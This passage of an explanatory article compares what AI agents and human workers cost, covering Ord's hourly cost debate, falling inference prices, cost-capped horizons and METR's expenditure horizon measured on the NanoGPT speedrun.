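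Ord replied that METR's real curves cross, so a newer model can be cheaper at some horizons and more expensive at others. He also said that even when a newer model's curve is better everywhere, the hourly cost can still rise at both its sweet spot and its saturation point. The cost at the saturation point can rise, because that point may lie much further along the new curve, but the cost at the sweet spot can't. A model that reaches a longer horizon at every budget must have a lower hourly cost at the budget of the old model's sweet spot, and its own best rate must be at least that low.

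The hourly cost at the saturation point can therefore rise even as work gets cheaper at every horizon the older model could reach. Ord measured something closer to the price of getting the last few minutes of horizon out of a model than to the price of typical work. The critic's cost ratios are better evidence about typical work, and they suggest that longer horizons have not depended on spending a growing share of what a human would cost. METR has since proposed its own dollar measure, the expenditure horizon, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

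If each attempt by an agent costs 3% of the human price, a buyer can afford about 33 attempts for the price of a human doing the task once. Whether that is enough to complete a task well beyond the agent's horizon depends on how quickly success falls with task length. On a logistic curve with METR's average slope, an agent succeeds about once in 12 attempts at a task 16 times as long as its horizon. If instead the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, it succeeds about once in 65,000 attempts.

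Ord wrote in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies* that, under a forecasting model based on the second assumption, retries can't make such long tasks affordable, even with rapidly falling prices. He also pointed to a study by Gus Hamilton suggesting that the risk of a fatal mistake falls as a run goes on. On the curve Hamilton fitted, the agent would succeed about once in 39 attempts, so retrying would cost slightly more than hiring a person. Ord thought the cost of checking all those attempts might then become the real obstacle.

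### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. They estimated how the cost of reaching a given score on each benchmark changed over time, using only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones.

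| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate, which matters most for agents, comes from only 13 data points, and its interval is too wide to rule out a rise in costs. On GPQA-Diamond, costs fell about 31-fold a year for models in the highest score range, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

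Erol and colleagues also found that, between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. The AIME cost therefore fell about threefold per year, much more slowly than Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the same competition, so the rate depends heavily on the method and the period.

Over the same months, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because a record score often takes a larger model or much more reasoning. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. Their estimates of the yearly rise are based on only five to seven models per benchmark.

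The researchers also measured how much slower progress would have been without the extra spending. On GPQA-Diamond, higher costs were associated with about half of the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, record scores improved only 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The SWE-bench result is consistent with the critic's finding that coding agents improved without their cost rising relative to the human cost, but the small sample makes it weak support.

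These falling prices are the basis of a different objection to Ord. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that high costs can matter in the short run, but doubts that they last. All the models in Ord's analysis were among the best available when they came out, so his figures don't show what the same performance costs a year later. Smaller models may match that performance by then, partly because developers can train them on the reasoning of larger ones.

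Ord had already allowed for a delay between when an agent can first do a task and when it can do it affordably. The delay depends on how far the agent's initial price exceeds the human price. Even if o3's price of $350 an hour was correct, it would drop below $120 in about six to eight months if prices fell fivefold to tenfold a year.

The delay would grow only if agents reached each new horizon at a higher multiple of the human cost. If that multiple doubled every year while inference prices fell tenfold a year, the delay would grow by three to four months each year. At the cost ratios the critic found, agents already cost less than people when they first reach a new horizon, so inference prices alone would cause no delay.

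## Comparing agents and people at equal spending

Recent agents usually cost far less than people on the tasks the agents complete, but some agents spend much more than others to complete tasks of the same length. Which agent has the longest horizon can therefore depend on whether cost is taken into account.

### How a cost cap reverses a ranking

Suppose skilled labor costs $120 an hour. Agent A can do tasks that take a person up to eight hours. Including failed attempts, it costs an average of $600 per success on eight-hour tasks and $30 per success on one-hour tasks. Agent B does three-hour tasks for $18 each and can't do anything longer.

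With no limit on spending, A's horizon is eight hours and B's is three. A also leads if each agent may spend as much as a person costs, because eight hours of labor cost $960. But if each may spend only a tenth of the human cost, the allowance is $12 for a one-hour task and $36 for a three-hour task. A one-hour task then costs more than $12 with A, while B completes a three-hour task for $18.

Finding the point where the ranking changes takes an assumption about A's costs at other lengths. If they follow a power law through the two known prices, A's cost ratio on a task of *t* hours is

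$$\text{cost ratio} = 0.25\,t^{\,0.44}$$

This gives the following cost-capped horizons.

| Most an agent may spend, as a share of human cost | A's horizon | B's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| 100% | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| 50% | 4.8 hours | 3 hours |
| 41% | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 25% | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 10% | 7.5 minutes | 3 hours |

B leads at any cap from 5% (the cost ratio of its three-hour tasks) to about 41%. The main objection to Ord's hourly costs is that they came from applying one dollar limit to tasks of every length. This calculation avoids that objection because the allowance grows with the task.

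### The expenditure horizon

A cost-capped horizon still requires each attempt to be scored as a success or a failure. Much research work has no natural pass mark. For example, a program can nearly always be made a little faster. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon for such work, which compares how much an agent and a person improve a result when they spend the same amount of money.

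The evaluator needs two curves. One gives the agent's score after spending *x* dollars, $s_A(x)$, and the other gives the score a person would reach for the same amount, $s_H(x)$. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person:

$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

In a made-up example, an agent and a person each try to speed up a program. The person speeds it up by 1% for every $2,500 spent, while the agent progresses quickly at first and then more slowly.

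| Spending | Agent's speedup | Person's speedup | Human cost of the agent's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | 0.2% | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% | $2,250 |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% | $2,750 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | $3,000 |
| $5,000 | 1.25% | 2.0% | $3,125 |

The curves cross at $3,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon. Someone with $5,000 who has to choose between the agent and the person should hire the person.

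### Pricing human effort on NanoGPT

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of this effort, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it, which came to 10 hours per 1%. The model's total for the six records from the interviews was about 37% too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, giving 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

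This figure is very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor alone runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% speedup between $1,600 and $3,900. The model also underestimated effort that left little trace in the code. It estimated about seven hours for a small change that took its contributor 40 hours of reading and experiments.

The estimate also leaves out background work. One contributor reported thinking and chatting about ideas for about 500 hours over the year, on top of the time spent on particular records. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took.

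METR also left out what people spent on GPUs, although it counted GPU time for the agents. This omission probably matters less, because the same contributor spent about $3,000 on computing in total, or $167 per record, compared with around $3,600 for 24 hours of labor.

### What the agents achieved

METR ran six models as agents. They started from a record set in March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and GPU time combined. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost.

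Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest is partly selecting lucky measurements. METR therefore reran the apparent improvements more than 40 times. The gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave both models a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and $2,300.

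These amounts are small compared with METR's $250,000 estimate of the value of people's work on the contest. Some of the agents' changes were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. If only those changes counted, the horizons would be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads training data, but described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, largely by adjusting the same few settings. One rejected change stopped training part of the network once the model was very close to the target, which was too specific to this contest to be useful elsewhere.

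METR thinks that its scaffold wasted money on experiments but that a more efficient one would not change the horizons much. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its final 1.5% at no cost, a person could match it for $3,750, so a cheaper run could raise the horizon from $3,300 to $3,750 at most. Once an agent stops improving, its expenditure horizon depends almost entirely on its final result rather than its spending.

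The assumed price of human effort matters far more. METR recalculated the horizons with two other prices. The table adds the implied speedup, which is each horizon divided by the price of 1%.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
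| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the price of human effort changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The top two models swap places at the lowest price, though METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved. METR expected the speedup at the crossing point to be fairly stable. Opus 4.8's speedup barely changes between $2,500 and $10,000, but it grows elevenfold between $1,000 and $2,500. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it seems to depend on the assumption that the agent would have made little further progress.

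The starting point also affects the result. When METR started agents from a much older record, Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements by name and applied them. METR excluded those runs and started from the March 2026 record instead, because none of the models seemed to recall later records. But that record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains for the agents to find and probably shortened their horizons.

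The results may also be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### Why agents lead at small budgets

METR had seen curves cross in this way before, on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks it published in 2024. When agents and human experts had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR notes that PaperBench shows a similar crossing, although neither benchmark used the crossing point as a measure of ability.

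An agent that achieves more than a person for $1,000 won't necessarily achieve more for $10,000 if it is simply run ten times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, such as better settings for a training run, which leaves little for a second run to pick. People are slower but can reach higher, so they keep finding improvements after the agent has run out.

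On this account, an agent's advantage on a problem depends on how much work similar agents, rather than people, have already done on it. An agent could have a long expenditure horizon on a program that thousands of engineers have improved by hand, but a short one on a program that last year's agents have worked on.

The NanoGPT curves fit this pattern. The newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, whereas a person's gain doubled with the spending. Suppose that at $1,000 an agent has a 0.9% speedup and a person has a 0.4% speedup, and the agent gains 0.2 percentage points per doubling. At $4,000 the agent has 1.3% and the person 1.6%. A better agent would start higher or gain more per doubling, so the curves would cross later, but they would still cross as long as the person's progress stayed steady.

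METR found that the human cost of a 1% speedup barely changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, but doubts that this would hold over a wider range. If people also run out of ideas as spending grows, the budget at which they start to outperform agents could be much larger, or there might be no such budget.

### Other ways to compare the two curves

An expenditure horizon marks the point where the agent stops being the better choice, but it doesn't measure how much money the agent saves before that point. METR's note of 24 July 2026 lists several other measures based on the same curves.

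Human-equivalent time is the time a person would need to match the score an agent reaches with a chosen budget. METR's usual horizon compares agents with a single point on each task's curve of human scores over time, the time people took to reach the passing score. Human-equivalent time uses the whole curve, so each run provides more information than a pass or a failure. But someone has to measure that curve, and for tasks that people either finish or don't, there may be no meaningful curve to measure.

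Cost saving is the largest gap between what a person would charge for a result and what the agent spends on it:

$$\text{cost saving} = \max_{x \ge 0}\,\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x\}$$

The function $s_H^{-1}$ converts the agent's score into the amount a person would need to spend to reach it. In the made-up example, the gap is widest at $1,000 of spending. A person would need $2,250 to achieve the same speedup as the agent, so the saving is $1,250.

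The saving also shows when to switch from the agent to the person. With $10,000, the person alone would achieve a 4% speedup. Spending $1,000 on the agent and then $9,000 on the person would give speedups of 0.9% and 3.6%, or 4.5% in total. The agent is therefore worth using even when the total budget is more than three times its expenditure horizon. This assumes the person can still find improvements at the same rate after the agent has finished. That follows from the apple-picking account, but it may not hold if the agent and the person find the same improvements.

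Two agents with the same expenditure horizon can save very different amounts. If another agent reached a 1.2% speedup for $100 and then stopped improving, its horizon would also be $3,000, but it would save $2,900, so a buyer would much prefer it.

Relative cost, the inverse of the cost ratio, is the human cost of a chosen result divided by the agent's cost. In the example, the person costs three times as much as the agent for a 0.6% speedup, 2.25 times as much for 0.9%, and the same amount for 1.2%. A relative cost therefore means little unless the evaluator states which result it refers to.

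The table shows all four measures for the same agent, with labor at $150 an hour. It also shows what happens to each measure when agents do better than people at every budget.

| Measure | Value in the example | When agents win at every budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent time | 15 hours, at $1,000 | Works only up to the best score measured for people |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,000 | Has no finite value, because the curves never cross |
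| Cost saving | $1,250 | May grow without limit as the budget grows |
| Relative cost | 2.25, at a 0.9% speedup | Still works for any result that people can reach |

METR considers relative cost the only one of these measures that reliably stays useful at that stage. If an agent could do everything a person could for a hundredth of the price, the ratio of human cost to agent cost would be 100, and it would rise to 200 if the agent's price halved. But this measure needs a human price, which doesn't exist for a result that people have never achieved.

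Measures that don't involve people avoid the problem. Evaluators can compare agents by their scores at a fixed budget, by the cost of reaching a fixed score, or by how much they gain from each increase in spending. METR also describes a score that subtracts the cost of the run, which requires the evaluator to decide how much money an improvement is worth. These measures would still rank agents after people had fallen behind, but they wouldn't show how an agent compares with the labor it might replace.

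### What changes the comparison

Wages can determine which agent has the longer task horizon. When human labor costs $120 an hour, agent A cannot do even a one-hour task for a tenth of the human cost. At $750 an hour, it can do eight-hour tasks within that limit and again has a longer horizon than B. If labor costs less than $60 an hour, B can no longer do three-hour tasks within the limit. The same agent may therefore be worth using in place of a specialist lawyer but not a data-entry clerk, even if both people would take the same time.

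Falling inference prices help A more than B. A's cost for an eight-hour task has to drop from $600 to $96 to be within a tenth of the human cost. If prices fall fivefold to tenfold a year, that would take 10 to 14 months. B would also become cheaper, but its horizon would stay at three hours because it can't do longer tasks at any price.

Cheaper tokens save less when most of the money goes on experiments. If model calls became free, a $10,000 run with the NanoGPT study's mix of costs would still cost $7,000 to $9,000, unless the agent also ran fewer experiments. People doing the same research also have to pay for experiments, so a fair comparison includes those costs on both sides. If each experiment costs $50,000, replacing a $150-an-hour researcher with an agent won't save much.

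These differences also make it hard to interpret a claim that agents do worse on costlier tasks. If "costlier" means that people would charge more, the claim may only restate that agents struggle with longer tasks. If it means that the agents spent more, poor performance could be causing the spending, because agents that get stuck keep spending. If it means that experiments are expensive, agents may do worse because they can afford fewer attempts to learn what works. An evaluator could separate the last possibility from the first by comparing tasks that take people equally long but differ in how much their experiments cost.

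Counting failed runs in A's price could also reverse the result. If the $600 covered only one attempt and half of the attempts failed, A would cost an average of $1,200 per success, more than the $960 a person would charge for an eight-hour task.

Data from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, show how much checking and repair can add to the bill. The benchmark tests models on work from 44 occupations. METR notes that its cost comparison combines the model's success rate with the costs of running it, having an expert review the output and redoing work that falls short. If the expert redoes unacceptable work from scratch, the average cost is

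$$\text{cost} = C + V + (1 - w)H$$

Here *C* is the model's cost, *V* the cost of reviewing its work, *w* the chance that the work is acceptable, and *H* the cost of having an expert do the task.

In GDPval, an expert's work on a task cost $361 on average, and reviewing a model's output cost $86. GPT-5's inference cost less than a dollar per task, 474 times cheaper than the expert, and its work was acceptable about 39% of the time. With review and rework included, the average cost was about $307 per task, a saving of only 15%. Retrying until the result was acceptable would lower the cost to about $222, but only if each new attempt were as likely to succeed as the first.

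Review costs would also push agent B over its limit. If checking a three-hour task takes 18 minutes, the review costs $36, which uses the whole allowance and leaves nothing for running B. A cap of a tenth of the human cost is therefore realistic only where checking is quick or automatic.

### People working with agents

Most comparisons treat the agent and the person as alternatives, although people often use agents as tools. METR expects a person who uses an agent well to do better than either would alone at any budget. But METR also points to an earlier study in which people did worse with AI help, so evaluators have to measure whether the agent helps.

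METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

This comparison counts only human time, so the saving in money could be smaller. At $120 an hour, 3.6 fewer hours of labor save $432. If Fable 5 used $432 more in tokens and experiments than Opus 4.6, the two combinations would cost the same. The pilot also had no group working without AI, so it measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of using AI.

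Even so, the result suggests that the NanoGPT horizons are incomplete evidence about AI research. An agent that runs out of ideas after a 1% speedup could still be valuable to a researcher who supplies ideas for it to test. But if people with agents always did better than people alone, the combination would have no finite expenditure horizon, and relative cost would again be the more useful measure.

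### Choosing a measure for a decision

Evaluators need a large budget to judge whether an agent could help someone carry out a cyber attack. A cap based on wages would be misleading because an attacker may be unable to hire an expert at any price. A $600 attack that would take an expert eight hours is a serious concern even if another agent is cheaper on three-hour tasks. The cost of each success is still worth reporting because it affects how many people could afford an attack and how often they could repeat it.

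Expenditure horizons are more relevant to the risk that AI speeds up its own development, because a company choosing between researchers and agents compares what each achieves for the money. METR writes that if the two curves stopped crossing across the whole range of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions. A horizon of $3,300 on one small contest falls far short of that. Evaluators would need to repeat the measurement on several problems, including some where progress comes in rare breakthroughs, which are harder to price than NanoGPT's steady gains.

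A firm that wants to automate a particular job can compare the full cost of acceptable work with and without the agent, using its own wages, tasks and review process. If more effort keeps improving the result, the firm can use cost saving to decide how much to spend on the agent before handing over to a person. Relative cost is a simpler measure for jobs with a fixed standard.

A 50% horizon also understates how much reliability matters to such a firm. Going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% the firm might be able to stop checking the work. METR suggests counting the "nines" of reliability, so that 90% success scores one, 99% scores two and 99.9% scores three. On that scale, going from 40% to 45% adds about 0.04, and going from 95% to 99% adds about 0.7.

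The most useful evidence for forecasting is a series of horizons at several cost caps, with the same tasks and method of counting costs throughout. If the uncapped horizon grows faster than the horizon at a tenth of the human cost, agents are reaching longer tasks before they can do them cheaply. If the capped horizon grows faster, the latest gains are coming mainly from lower costs. Forecasters should keep wages fixed when they compare years, because a rise in human pay would make agents look better even if their abilities and prices stayed the same.
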